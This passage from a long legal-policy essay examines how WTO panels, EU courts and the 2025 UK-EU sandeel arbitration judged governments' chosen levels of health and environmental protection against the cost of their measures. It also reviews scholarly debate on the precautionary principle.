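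The distinction worked against Australia, because a total ban allows no risk from imports and Australia had said it would accept a very low one. The ban therefore went beyond Australia's own level, and a milder measure might have been enough. The Appellate Body suggested in a footnote that a measure stricter than the stated level could breach the general rule against unnecessary measures. But it could not say whether a milder measure would have been enough, because Australia's report had listed five options, from heat treatment to gutting the fish, without assessing how far each would reduce the overall risk. The Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding under Article 5.6 and did not make a new one.

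The treaty does not expressly require governments to state their level of protection, but the Appellate Body found an implied duty to do so because Article 5.6 would be unworkable otherwise. The level need not be a number, but it must be precise enough to show whether an alternative measure would meet it. If it is too vague, or if the government states none, a panel may infer the level from the measure actually in force.

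### Zero risk in Geneva and in Brussels

In the salmon case the panel had also said that a risk assessment could not rest on the idea of "zero risk", because almost every import carries some remote possibility of harm. The European Communities, a third party in the case, called this remark perplexing and feared that people would take it to mean that governments could not choose zero risk as their level of protection. The Appellate Body answered that assessing a risk and choosing a level of protection are separate questions. A government has to assess a real risk, but it may decide to accept no risk.

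Less than two years later, the Commission wrote that precautionary measures must not aim at zero risk. The two positions are compatible, because trade law governs what a government owes to other countries, and a government can hold itself to a stricter rule. But the Commission was advising Europe's own authorities not to use a freedom that the EU had defended at the WTO.

The choice between these rules matters to the level test because, if the level is zero, every alternative that leaves any risk fails the second part of the footnote's test. A ban is then safe from challenge under Article 5.6 unless some milder measure removes the risk entirely. The Commission's rule prevents authorities from setting the level at zero but still lets them set it at one in a billion, which would usually have the same effect.

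Under the SPS Agreement, a government that sets its level of protection at zero risk still needs evidence of a real risk, and it will have trouble explaining why it accepts a comparable risk from something else.

### The circularity objection

Critics of the level test can object that any measure is proportionate to the level it achieves. In the earlier example of four measures against one disaster, suppose the authority picks a measure first and then announces the residual risk as its chosen level. Light inspection leaves a yearly probability of 5 in 10,000 and the ban leaves 1 in 10 million, and each is the cheapest measure that achieves its own level. All four measures pass the test in this way. A measure could fail only if another were both cheaper and at least as safe.

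The Appellate Body avoided this problem by refusing to infer Australia's level of protection from its ban, which kept the level separate from the measure. But it allowed panels to infer the level from the measure when a government states its level too vaguely, and the problem then returns. Had Australia said nothing about its level, a panel could have inferred zero risk from the ban, and no option that let in raw salmon could have achieved that level. Australia was open to challenge under Article 5.6 because it had said that it did not seek zero risk.

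Three requirements could answer the objection: a government must state its level of protection first, state it precisely, and keep it consistent across comparable hazards.

### Stating the level first

An authority that publishes its level of protection before it considers any measure cannot adjust the level to fit the one it prefers. But the Appellate Body required only that the level come first in the reasoning, not in time. Article 5.6 covers existing measures as well as new ones, and the salmon ban was twenty years older than the treaty. A government can also decide privately on a ban, publish a level that only a ban would meet, and then adopt the ban.

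Stating one level of protection for a whole field works better, because officials cannot tailor it to a single product. Australia did this for quarantine. But the same words had to cover both salmon and apples, so they had to be general, and much depended on how officials applied them in each case.

### Stating it precisely

Australia's rules for apples show how much can depend on that step. Australia banned New Zealand apples in 1921, two years after New Zealand found fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees, in Auckland. In 2006, after New Zealand's fourth request since 1986, Australian officials completed a risk analysis that would allow imports under strict conditions, such as orchard inspections and disinfection. New Zealand challenged the conditions at the WTO, which ruled on the appeal in *Australia* (2010).

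The officials expressed Australia's level as "reducing risk to a very low level, but not to zero". To apply it, they estimated the likelihood that a pest would enter, establish itself and spread during a year of imports without special measures. They put that likelihood into one of six bands, rated the consequences on a six-step scale from negligible to extreme, and looked up the combination in a grid. A result of "negligible" or "very low" risk met the level, and anything higher required measures. The grid therefore also shows the likelihood that Australia would accept for each degree of harm.

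| Consequences if the pest spreads | Highest yearly likelihood accepted without measures |
|---|---|
| Negligible or very low | Any |
| Low | 30% |
| Moderate | 5% |
| High | 1 in 1,000 |
| Extreme | 1 in 1 million |

Australia's level of protection was therefore much more precise than its wording suggests, and it covered severity as well as probability. For fire blight, officials rated the consequences "high" and the likelihood "very low", meaning a probability between 0.1% and 5%. Together these ratings gave a "low" risk, one step above what Australia accepted.

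New Zealand challenged the numbers that the officials had assigned to their verbal ratings. The officials had rated the chance that the bacteria would pass from an infested apple to a living plant as "negligible", meaning that it "would almost certainly not occur". They gave it a range from zero to 1 in a million, with every value in between equally likely, which averages 1 in 2 million. An event this unlikely for one apple could still happen regularly across the whole trade. The officials expected about 150 million apples a year, of which 3.9%, nearly 6 million, would carry the bacteria. Multiplying those 6 million apples by the average chance gives about three transfers a year, before allowing for the many apples that would end up nowhere near a suitable plant.

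According to New Zealand, the estimates implied an outbreak about once in 22 years. If the top of the range had been 1 in 100 million, with nothing else changed, the figure would have been once in 2,220 years, a yearly likelihood of about 0.05%, which is in the next band down. On Australia's grid, the risk would then have been "very low", and the apples could have come in without special measures.

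Australia replied that any match between words and numbers is bound to be arbitrary. The Appellate Body held that in a method of this kind the match must be objectively justifiable, because an inflated number at one step can raise the final result. It agreed with the panel that this flaw alone put the measures in breach of the rules on risk assessment. Precision therefore helped New Zealand, mainly because Australia had published its working, which gave New Zealand much more to attack than the words "very low" alone would have.

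The case also showed that a level of protection stated in words gives little guidance to the people who must apply it. New Zealand's proposed alternative was simply to limit imports to mature apples without symptoms. The panel asked its scientific experts whether this would achieve Australia's level without telling them what the level was, and the Appellate Body had reservations about that approach. Scientists can estimate the risk an alternative leaves, but whether that risk meets the level is a legal question for the panel. The Appellate Body also found that the panel had relied too much on the faults in Australia's analysis instead of making its own finding that the alternative would work. It reversed the panel's conclusion on fire blight under Article 5.6, but again lacked the facts to reach its own.

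India banned poultry and other products from countries that reported bird flu, even in mild forms, and the United States complained to the WTO. In *India* (2015), the Appellate Body reviewed how the panel had worked out India's level of protection. The United States had called the level "quite low", judging by India's controls on bird flu at home. India had described it as the "prevention of ingress" of the virus. The panel rejected that description because it did not show how much risk India would tolerate.

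The panel then looked at the ban and at how bird flu spreads. Previous panels had treated bans as evidence of a zero-risk level, but wild birds and smuggling also spread the virus, and an import ban stops neither. The panel therefore concluded that India's level was "very high or very conservative". International animal health standards, which allow trade from affected countries under certain conditions, would achieve that level, so the ban was too restrictive.

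India argued on appeal that the United States had lost its case by identifying the wrong level of protection, but the Appellate Body disagreed. Stating the level is "both a prerogative and an obligation" of the defending government. The complaining country must offer evidence about the level, but the panel must identify it and would normally give weight to the defending government's account. According to *Identifying the Appropriate Level of Protection (SPS)*, a post on a trade-law blog, the panel must consider all the evidence and need not defer completely to that account, but the ruling is ambiguous on whether the panel must look to the contested measure.

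The level of protection the panel identified decided the result. If it had inferred a level of zero from the ban, no alternative could have reached that level, and the ban would have survived under Article 5.6 even though it could not reach zero either. The panel avoided this circular reasoning by asking what the ban could actually achieve, but that approach works only for hazards that also arrive by other routes.

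### Keeping it consistent

The most effective reply is to examine the government's consistency, because the way it treats other hazards is evidence it did not produce for the case. Australia lost on this point in the salmon ruling. It banned uncooked salmon but let in bait herring and live ornamental fish, often without controls. The panel found that these carried at least as much risk of disease as the salmon.

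The WTO judges applied the three-part test they had first set out in the hormones case. A government fails it if it sets different levels of protection in comparable situations, the difference is arbitrary or unjustifiable, and the difference results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Situations are comparable if they involve a risk of the same disease, even just one, or of similar consequences. For the last part of the test, the judges relied on several warning signs taken together, including the size of the gap between a ban and free entry, the lack of a proper risk assessment, and the unexplained change between the 1995 and 1996 reports. The panel had suggested that pressure from Australian salmon producers might explain the change.

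In the hormones dispute, a difference that the Appellate Body itself considered arbitrary had passed the same test. Europe banned growth hormones for cattle but allowed two antibacterial drugs that also promote growth in piglets, despite suspicions that the drugs cause cancer. The Appellate Body did not accept that this amounted to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. New Zealand's consistency claim over apples also failed. An inconsistent level of protection therefore breaches trade law only if the inconsistency results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

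The treaty also recognises that people accept some health risks voluntarily, so a stricter level of protection for contaminated meat than for tobacco need not be arbitrary. Consistency does not determine which level is right, because a country that treats salmon more strictly than bait can remove the difference by relaxing one rule or tightening the other.

New hazards are harder to compare. Australia could compare one fish with another because both might carry the same diseases. With a technology unlike anything before it, people will disagree about which hazard is comparable, and their choice may determine the level of protection. Cost per death avoided is a common measure for unlike hazards, but using it brings back the cost-benefit reasoning that the level test leaves out.

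The circularity objection fails if a government states its level of protection early and precisely and applies it evenly, because some measures will then fall short of that level and others will be stricter than it requires. Someone may still think the level far too strict, but that is a complaint about the political choice, and the SPS Agreement gives other governments few ways to pursue it.

### What has become of appeals

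The Appellate Body can no longer develop these rules. The United States blocked new appointments, which left too few members to hear new appeals from December 2019. In June 2020 a trade-law blog, quoted by the advocacy group Third World Network, called the latest ruling the last "for now". By then the EU and 20 other WTO members had set up an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between them. The United States stayed out and objected to funding it from the WTO's regular budget.

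Panels still hear cases, and the rulings on salmon, apples and poultry remain their fullest guidance. But outside the interim arrangement, a government that loses can stop the panel's report from taking effect by appealing to a court that has no judges. Tribunals under other treaties have faced similar questions, as one did in 2025 over a British ban on sandeel fishing.

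## How courts and tribunals judge a measure against the chosen level

WTO judges ask whether a less restrictive measure would achieve a government's chosen level of protection, but their treaty gives them almost no way to ask whether that level is worth its cost. The EU courts in Luxembourg can also consider cost, because EU law makes weighing advantages against disadvantages part of proportionality. The tribunal that ruled on Britain's sandeel ban in 2025 could do so too. All of them have left the choice of level to governments, but they have been much less clear about what follows when that level turns out to be expensive.

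### Pfizer and the antibiotic in animal feed

The leading EU case concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed in small doses to make animals grow faster. In December 1998 the Council, made up of national ministers, banned it and three other antibiotics as growth promoters. Ministers feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant to it and pass that resistance on to bacteria in people. Virginiamycin belongs to the same family as drugs that hospitals wanted for infections other antibiotics could no longer cure. Pfizer sued to have the ban annulled. It was the only producer of virginiamycin in the world, according to *Precautionary principle*, a commentary on the case.

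The science was unsettled. Denmark had banned virginiamycin in January 1998. That July, the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition reviewed Denmark's reasons and found no immediate risk to public health there. Another group of EU scientists was still working on a report on antibiotic resistance, due in mid-1999. Pfizer asked the judge to suspend the EU ban until the case was over. The judge refused because, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, "the potential consequences for public health would be very serious" if resistance did increase.

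The full judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), upheld the ban. The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) first considered when an authority may act at all. An authority may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning a conjecture without scientific support. It also may not take zero risk as its standard, because nobody can prove that feeding antibiotics to animals is harmless now and always will be. An authority that demanded such proof could ban every additive on the market. But it need not wait for conclusive proof of harm if the available science adequately supports the existence of the risk.

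The judges then turned to the level of protection. They left it to the EU institutions to decide what probability and severity of harm society will not accept, and the General Court reused this definition in its 2018 insecticide judgment. The treaty requires a high level of health protection, though not necessarily the highest that is technically possible. In setting the threshold, an authority may consider:

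- how severe and widespread the harm would be
- whether it would persist or could be reversed
- whether it might appear only after a delay
- how concrete the danger looks on current knowledge.

The judges' list, which they did not present as complete, does not mention the cost of preventing the harm. Its last item brings the strength of the evidence into the choice of level, so an authority can tolerate less of a well-supported danger than of a speculative one. Antibiotic resistance was a serious concern under most of the other items. It can be very hard to reverse once it is common, and a drug that stops working can no longer help any of the patients who need it. The Council could therefore treat even an uncertain chance of resistance as unacceptable.

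Pfizer's strongest evidence was the opinion of the animal nutrition committee. The judges answered that scientific experts have neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility, so the institutions may depart from their advice if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The judges found that the Council had given such reasons by relying on Danish research and on reports from other scientific bodies. On the same day, the Court of First Instance decided *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a parallel case over bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics. The Council won that case too, although it had not obtained an opinion from the committee.

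### How closely the judges looked at costs

The judges in *Pfizer* tested proportionality by the lenient standard that EU courts use for farm policy. A measure is unlawful under this standard only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim, so a judge can think a ban unwise and still uphold it.

Pfizer argued that doctors' overuse of antibiotics caused most of the resistance in people, so a ban on feed additives missed the main source, and that the Council should have waited for more research. The judges replied that the ban could reduce the danger even if other sources remained, and that the Council did not have to tolerate a risk it had found unacceptable while scientists investigated. This test is looser than the Commission's guidance, under which a measure should make it possible to achieve the chosen level of protection. The judges asked whether the ban would help but did not work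 out how much risk would remain.

The judges described cost-benefit analysis as one form of proportionality in risk management. The Commission's guidance had put costs and benefits under a separate heading, so the ruling made it clearer that a court can review them as part of proportionality. But the review was mild. The judges started from the rule that public health takes precedence over economic considerations, and accepted that the importance of the aim could justify even substantial losses for a company. They also noted that farmers could do without growth promoters, though at some extra cost, and that Sweden had banned them in 1986.

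The costs of the virginiamycin ban were easy to justify because farmers had a workable alternative and the possible harm was grave. The judges did not have to decide whether a ban would be proportionate if it cost many times more than the harm it prevented.

### Measures attacked as too strict

A national level of protection can be very strict. In *Hahn* (2002), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered an Austrian prosecution over smoked fish that contained *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that can kill frail people and unborn babies. Austria tolerated none of it in the fish, while EU scientific advisers thought the aim should be to keep it below 100 bacteria per gram. The Court allowed the Austrian rule because EU law had not set a common limit for such fish, and without one each country could decide how far to protect its people's health.

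The Austrian rule allowed no bacteria in the sample that inspectors tested, which is different from the zero-risk standard that the judges had rejected in *Pfizer* six weeks earlier. A packet that passes may still contain a few bacteria outside the sample. Austria had also acted against a known cause of fatal illness, not a hypothetical risk.

In *Toolex* (2000), the Court of Justice upheld Sweden's ban on the industrial use of trichloroethylene, a solvent that the EU then classed as a suspected carcinogen. Toolex Alpha, which made machinery for producing compact discs, used the solvent to remove grease. Scientists could not identify a safe level of exposure, so an exposure limit would not reliably have protected workers. The Commission's guidance had already addressed this problem.

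Sweden granted exemptions to companies that had no safer substitute, provided they kept looking for one and did not expose workers to unacceptable risk. The Court counted these exemptions in the ban's favour. Through them, costs affected how strictly the ban applied to each company, although Sweden did not assign a monetary value to cancer or relax its general aim.

### Measures attacked as too lax

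A measure also fails the level test if it leaves too much risk, and governments and campaigners have sued the Commission on that ground. For example, Sweden challenged the Commission's 2003 approval of the weedkiller paraquat, and the Court of First Instance annulled it in 2007. One worker in a Guatemalan field study had absorbed 118% of the exposure regulators considered acceptable. The judges held that exposure above the limit under the proposed conditions of use ruled out approval, and they did not weigh the excess against the benefit to farmers.

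Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* treats the precautionary principle as an inner limit on the EU institutions' broad discretion. That limit is strictest in Paraquat, where the rules already contained a number and so left the judges little discretion to defer to.

France did worse when it challenged a decision without such a number. After the BSE crisis, EU rules required farmers to destroy all or part of a flock of sheep or goats if one animal had a disease of the same family, such as scrapie. In 2007 and 2008 the Commission relaxed these rules so that, if tests had ruled out BSE, farmers could sell meat from the rest of the flock, provided the older animals passed a rapid test. France argued that the tests could miss early infections and that scientists had not excluded a danger to people. The judge hearing the urgent application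 suspended the new rules, but the General Court upheld them in *France v Commission* (2011), and France lost again on appeal in 2013.

The Commission accepted that the relaxed rules might expose people to slightly more risk than the old ones. It judged the increase acceptable because these diseases were so rare and evidence was lacking that any of them except BSE passed from sheep or goats to people. The judges allowed it to take the burden of the old rules into account, and neither side had to show that the relaxed rules were as safe. A government can therefore lose its preferred level of protection when the EU institutions choose a different one for the whole Union.

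In urgent proceedings before the main cases were decided, the judges favoured the more cautious side in both *Pfizer* and *France v Commission*. They left in force the ban that the company was challenging in *Pfizer*, and suspended the Commission's relaxation of the rules in *France v Commission*.

A more recent challenge concerned the insecticide cypermethrin. The European Food Safety Authority, which assesses such risks for the EU, had found serious concerns for bees and for life in rivers and lakes. The Commission nevertheless renewed the approval on condition that users reduced exposure, mainly by limiting spray drift. Pesticide Action Network Europe, a campaign group, argued that the conditions were too weak, but the General Court rejected its case in February 2024. EU pesticide law forbids products with unacceptable effects on the environment, and the court accepted that the Commission,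 as the body managing the risk, could rely on such conditions to bring the effects within that standard. The court thus applied the level test to the risk that remained under those conditions, rather than to the risk of unrestricted spraying.

### Fifteen laws and rulings compared

The cases above were all disputes that somebody chose to bring. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) covers a broader set of 15 EU laws and court rulings. It compares how severe the possible harm was, how much evidence the authorities required, and how strict the resulting action was.

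Research has found that lawmakers did not follow the European Commission's guidance consistently. It was often unclear how much uncertainty, or how serious a hazard, was enough to trigger the precautionary principle. Judges were more consistent and generally required plausible evidence of a hazard. This fits the *Pfizer* line of cases, in which judges examined whether there was a real risk more closely than they examined the measure's cost.

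Syngenta, a pesticide company, invited Garnett and Parsons to do the study while it was suing the Commission over limits on one of its insecticides. Cranfield University's *An empirical study of the use of the precautionary principle* reports that the company insisted that they have complete academic freedom. Garnett and Parsons used the Commission's guidance as a benchmark without prescribing a correct interpretation of the principle.

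The review's three attributes don't include the chosen level of protection. Someone who compares severity and evidence with strictness is close to applying the risk-size test, and may call two laws inconsistent because they treat similar risks differently. Under the level test, the difference could be legitimate if the lawmakers had chosen different levels, or if a mild measure was enough to achieve the chosen level in one case but not in the other. The review is therefore better evidence that EU practice was uneven than that any particular measure was disproportionate.

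### The sandeel arbitration

Sandeels are small fish that seabirds, seals and larger fish eat in great numbers. People rarely eat them, but EU boats, mainly Danish, catch them in the North Sea for fishmeal and fish oil. In 2024 the EU held about 97% of the quota and the United Kingdom about 3%, though the UK had not let its own boats fish its share since 2021. On 26 March 2024, the UK closed English waters of the North Sea to sandeel fishing and the Scottish Government closed all Scottish waters, to leave more food for other animals.

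The EU objected under the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which has governed its relations with Britain since Brexit. The agreement lets each side decide on conservation measures in its own waters. SPICe Spotlight (2025), a blog by the Scottish Parliament's researchers, lists the main limits: a government must base its measures on the best available science, apply them equally to both sides' boats, consult the other side first, and have regard to a set of principles. One of these is applying "proportionate and non-discriminatory measures". The agreement also guaranteed each side's boats full access to the other's waters during an adjustment period that ended on 30 June 2026.

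Three arbitrators heard the case in The Hague in January 2025 and ruled on 28 April. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025), both sides agreed that each may set its level of environmental protection as high as it wants, and the tribunal said that determining that level was not its role. The EU also accepted that the closures had a legitimate aim and could contribute to it.

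The EU did dispute the science. British advisers had used a computer model of the North Sea food web to predict what would happen if fishing stopped. The tribunal found that the model probably overestimated the benefits because of how the advisers had calculated the number of sandeels killed by fishing. But it held that the closures had an objective connection to the best available advice, which covered more than the model, and it dismissed this claim. It also rejected the claim of discrimination. The closures affected the EU far more than the UK, but only because of the quota shares both sides had agreed.

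### What "having regard to" proportionality requires

The central dispute was over the meaning of "having regard to". The UK argued that deciding "having regard to" a principle only requires a government to consider it in good faith, so a government that had considered proportionality could still adopt a disproportionate measure. The EU argued that the measure itself should reflect the principle.

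The arbitrators took a position between the two. They held that a government must assess a measure's proportionality, including its likely effects in practice, and consider the result when it decides. The result is "informative but not determinative", so a government may depart from it for a reason. The tribunal would therefore examine whether ministers had considered and actually weighed the relevant factors, without substituting its own judgment for theirs.

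The measure's likely contribution to its aim had to be weighed against its economic, social and other consequences. The arbitrators held that benefits need not exceed costs. The two may have no common unit, some effects are hard to weigh, and people reasonably disagree about how much each should count. Even if everything could be measured in the same unit, a measure might be proportionate when it did somewhat more harm than good. But "the greater the margin by which the harm exceeds the benefit", the more doubtful its proportionality becomes.

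The sandeel tribunal required a comparison of costs with benefits and treated considering milder alternatives as useful but not obligatory for a government, so it did not apply the level test. It did not find the WTO's necessity test particularly helpful. Its approach was not quite the risk-size test either, because it did not set a value for a seabird and would accept a measure whose costs exceeded its benefits.

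Neither government had stated its level of protection precisely enough for the search for alternatives to be decisive. Both described aims, such as increasing the sandeel stock and improving the food supply for its predators, without saying how much would be enough. The EU proposed closing only the areas where seabirds feed while rearing chicks. If the aim is simply "more", a partial closure falls short almost by definition, because it protects fewer sandeels than a full one. If the UK had chosen a figure, say a 5% increase in seabirds, the EU could have tried to show that a partial closure would reach it. The tribunal said it could not assess the EU's proposal, mainly because the EU had not specified it well enough.

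### Why the English closure failed and the Scottish one passed

The tribunal examined the two closures separately because different ministers had decided on them, on different evidence.

| | English waters | Scottish waters |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost to EU boats | £41.2 million a year | £3.1 to £4.0 million a year |
| Main predicted benefit | 7% more seabirds by weight in about ten years | Likely gains for sandeels, seabirds, whitefish and marine mammals, without a single figure |
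| EU access rights in the papers for ministers | One sentence denying any breach | Listed among the key considerations |
| Reason for acting before July 2026 | No analysis | Heavy seabird deaths from bird flu in 2022 |
| Result | Breach | No breach |

The figures for England are not directly comparable. The 7% came from a simulation in which fishing stopped in all UK waters, including Scotland's, while the £41.2 million was the value of fish landed, before fuel, wages and other costs. At the average profit margin that the UK later cited for EU boats, 12.6%, those landings would yield about £5 million a year in profit. Boats could also recover some of the loss by catching other fish or fishing for sandeel elsewhere, although the two sides disagreed about how much.

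The tribunal held that the English closure breached the duty to have regard to proportionality, and consequently the guarantee of full access, because omissions in the English papers had compromised the whole weighing exercise. The papers discussed the fishing industry's economic losses but not the EU's treaty right of access, which both sides had agreed to partly for the sake of stability. They also did not analyse why the closure could not wait until the adjustment period was over. The tribunal did not find that £41.2 million was too much to pay for 7% more seabirds. It noted that the benefits were probably overestimated and that the costs to the EU might be underestimated, but held that such errors do not on their own show a failure to have regard to proportionality.

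Scottish officials had told their ministers about the adjustment period and the EU's likely objections. They had compared a full closure with a closure of one fishing area, a seasonal closure and a voluntary one, and cited bird flu as the reason for urgency. Their final assessment concluded that the money lost did not outweigh the expected environmental gains. The arbitrators did not say whether they agreed, because they read the duty as requiring only that the Scottish Government weigh the two.

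The much lower cost may have made the Scottish decision easier to defend, but the ruling isn't based on that. A closure with the same costs and benefits as the English one could have passed if ministers had received a better paper.

### What Britain did after the ruling

The British response shows how little the duty can constrain the outcome. The UK Government's *Response to arbitration tribunal final report*, dated 2 May 2025, described the fault as a "procedural error" and said that the UK had no legal obligation to reverse the closure while it worked on compliance. In a statement carried by EU Reporter, the European Commission stressed the other half of the ruling, saying that both sides' freedom to regulate had limits and that the UK had to comply immediately.

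British officials then redid the weighing. In advice to ministers dated 13 May (UK Government, 2025), they put the EU's loss at about £30 million a year in the worst case. The Danish government had estimated £13 million, and the earlier British figure was about £40 million. The officials noted that EU boats had caught about 60% of their sandeel quota in the first year of the closure. They also noted that Danish fishmeal and fish oil producers had reported falls in output of up to 48%, though the closure might not have been the only cause.

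This time the officials devoted several passages to the EU's access rights. They argued that the need was too urgent to wait, because seabirds were in decline and bird flu was still spreading. They rejected a partial closure because covering the birds' feeding grounds would require closing nearly as large an area as the full closure, and protecting only the best sandeel grounds would cost the EU fleet about as much. They also rejected temporarily reopening the fishery until July 2026, because boats would gain only parts of two seasons. Ministers decided on 19 May to keep English waters closed.

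On the same day, the UK and the EU agreed to extend access to each other's waters from July 2026 to June 2038. The extension weakened any argument that the UK need only wait a year, and it gave the EU a longer-lasting interest in access to be weighed. The UK asked for four more weeks. In a second paper of 17 June, the UK Government (2025) concluded that the result was the same even with full weight given to the new arrangement, because a need too urgent to wait until 2026 was certainly too urgent to wait until 2038. On 25 June it told the EU that it now complied and that the closures would stay, according to *Response to arbitration tribunal final report* (2025), a reprint of its updated statement.

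The UK therefore considered the closure that had breached the agreement in April to be lawful in June, with the same boundaries and the same aim. This is a natural result of a duty only to have regard to something. The ruling still improved the decision, since the British government had to explain why it was overriding a right it had promised to respect and to examine a delay it had not analysed before. A duty to adopt only proportionate measures would have let the arbitrators ask whether that explanation was good enough. In the 2020 negotiations, the EU had proposed a clause requiring new technical measures to be proportionate, but it was left out of the final text.

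### How far costs can undo the choice

In the invented example of four measures against one disaster, these courts might disagree if the authority has chosen a level of protection that only the ban can reach, at a cost of about twenty times its benefits.

Under the WTO's food and disease rules, the cost would not count against the ban if no milder measure achieved the chosen level of protection. An EU judge following *Pfizer* would put health before economic considerations and ask whether the ban was manifestly inappropriate. The authority would probably win, but the ban in *Pfizer* was cheap, and the judgment gives no ratio of cost to benefit at which the answer would change. The sandeel arbitrators would say that a ratio of twenty to one casts serious doubt on the ban, then ask whether the authority had considered the gap and given its reasons. British safety regulators would probably find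 that the law did not require the ban, because their rules of thumb for gross disproportion stop well short of twenty to one.

Authorities that have lost on costs, as the Commission did over fipronil and the UK did over English waters, lost because of what they left out of the comparison. The judges did not find in either case that a properly weighed measure cost too much for the protection it gave. A government's right to choose its level of protection is therefore secure, but nobody can yet say at what cost, if any, a court would stop it from insisting on that level.

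## Arguments for letting the level or the risk decide

The courts left open whether cost and the size of the risk should limit a government's choice of level of protection. Scholars disagree on the question, though each side's position depends partly on the other's.

### Matching precaution to the threat

The philosopher of science Daniel Steel writes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the aggressiveness of a precaution should "correspond to the plausibility and severity of the threat". This is a form of the risk-size test, but an authority can apply it without a numerical probability because Steel refers to plausibility instead. He adds that cost comparisons must not turn scientific uncertainty into grounds for continual delay.

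Steel wanted proportionality to answer the familiar objection that the precautionary principle is either trivial or self-contradictory. If it means only that precautions do not require complete certainty, it is trivial, because no reasonable person thinks they do. If it requires action against every plausible and serious hazard, it contradicts itself, because precautions can create serious hazards too. Antibiotics given before surgery, for example, prevent infections but also encourage resistant bacteria, so the principle would recommend both giving and withholding them. Critics such as the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Steel cites, argue that people miss this contradiction because they fixate on one threat at a time.

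Nuclear power is a larger example. According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, countries opened 409 reactors in the 32 years before the Chernobyl accident and only 194 in the three decades after it. Opponents saw the slowdown as precaution against accidents and long-lived waste. The OECD asks whether avoiding nuclear power is still the precautionary choice now that climate change is a far greater danger, and it advises governments to optimise trade-offs across connected risks.

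This is a difficulty for the level test, which usually deals with one hazard at a time. In the example of four measures against one disaster, suppose the ban drives people to a substitute that kills 15 a year. The disaster would have killed ten a year on average, so the ban does more harm than doing nothing. But if the chosen level is 1 in a million, the ban is the only measure that reaches it. Adding the 15 deaths to the ban's burden changes nothing, because the test only compares the burdens of measures that reach the level. The authority could set a second level for the substitute, but then perhaps no measure would meet both. The risk-size test avoids this difficulty because it adds up all the deaths.

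Steel makes his own test more precise with two requirements. The first, consistency, is that an authority may not justify a precaution by a version of the principle that would also forbid it. A rule against anything that might possibly do irreversible harm will often fail this requirement, because the precaution might do such harm too. The authority would then need a rule that demands some scientific evidence. The second, efficiency, is that the authority should prefer the cheaper of the precautions it can consistently recommend.

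Steel's efficiency requirement is closer to the level test than his rough definition is. If all four measures in the example were consistent, the efficient choice would be light inspection, which is the cheapest but leaves half the risk. An authority that wanted more protection would have to say how much a precaution must provide, and so would be choosing a level.

The political scientist Majone (2002), in *What Price Safety?*, made a more mathematical case for weighing risks. He started from a theorem of decision theory that the only consistent rule is to minimise expected loss, which is the sum of all possible losses weighted by their probabilities. He compared this with the minimax rule, which ignores probabilities and picks the action with the least bad worst case.

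In Majone's example, one action causes ten deaths if an uncertain event happens and none if it doesn't, while the other causes one death either way. Minimax always favours the second action. Expected loss favours it only if the event has a probability above 1 in 10. At 1 in 1,000, the first action causes an expected 0.01 deaths, while the second causes one death for certain. He thought the precautionary principle shared minimax's disregard for probability, because it directs regulators' attention to particular feared events.

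The criticism applies only partly to the level test, because that test uses probabilities. An authority that tolerated a 1 in 500 chance of ten deaths could take the first action when the chance was 1 in 1,000. But if the chance were 1 in 400 and the level covered only the ten-death event, the authority would have to take the second action, accepting one certain death to avoid an expected 0.025 deaths.

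Majone accepted that the precautionary principle may be useful in one case, where losses have no upper bound and so nobody can calculate an expected value. He gave serious and irreversible damage as an example, although irreversible damage can still have a limit.

### Why a society might fix a level

The risk-size test leaves out who gains and who loses. In the example, it favours heavier inspection over redesigning the plants, even if the plants' owners keep the whole saving and their neighbours bear the whole risk. The level test limits the neighbours' risk, however much the owners could save by exceeding the limit.

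Applegate (2002), in *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, reports a related argument by the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld. When the science is uncertain, regulators will make mistakes, and somebody must bear the burden of them. Precaution places that burden on the people who benefit from a hazardous activity instead of those it might injure. Geistfeld did not reject cost-benefit analysis, but he wanted regulators to use the values that potential victims would reasonably choose. An authority could do this by raising the value of an avoided death, much as British safety regulators do with their factor for gross disproportion. The argument therefore supports giving victims extra weight, but not necessarily a fixed level of protection.

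Who may impose how much risk on whom is still a political question that science cannot answer. In *The precautionary principle and its normative challenges* (2006), René von Schomberg, a European Commission official writing in a personal capacity, put the choice of level at the centre of the Commission's framework and called it "the essential normative political choice". He defined an "adverse" effect as one that breaches the chosen level, because words like "serious" or "significant" would only start a new argument about how serious or significant an effect must be.

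A society can also choose a level of protection when it has no reliable probabilities. Majone disputed that probabilities can be wholly unknown. He argued that someone who is completely ignorant about which of several events will happen must treat them as equally likely. But the probabilities then depend on how the person lists the events. If the list contains only "disaster" and "no disaster", the chance of disaster is one half. If it separates two kinds of disaster, the chance becomes two thirds, although the person has learned nothing new.

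Von Schomberg noted in 2006 that climate policy had no clearly defined standard for an unacceptable rise in temperature. Governments agreed on one in the 2015 Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C, although scientists still could not say exactly how much warming a given amount of emissions would cause.

But choosing a level under uncertainty is easier than checking whether a measure meets it. Von Schomberg observed that authorities hardly ever express the level as a number, and that they cannot when scientific uncertainty is large. Officials then apply stand-in standards, which change with knowledge. In 1994, for example, a Dutch advisory committee judged a herbicide-resistant oilseed rape by comparing its effects with what happens in nature. Until a few years before von Schomberg wrote, people had generally believed that genes did not flow between species naturally,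 so gene flow from modified crops looked unacceptable. It became acceptable after scientists found that it does occur in nature.

Other possible standards were existing farming and sustainable farming. Von Schomberg traced conflicts between European scientific committees mainly to their different choices of standard, and hardly at all to different estimates of the probability of major harm. A vague level of protection therefore leaves part of the political choice to expert committees, where the public is less likely to notice it.

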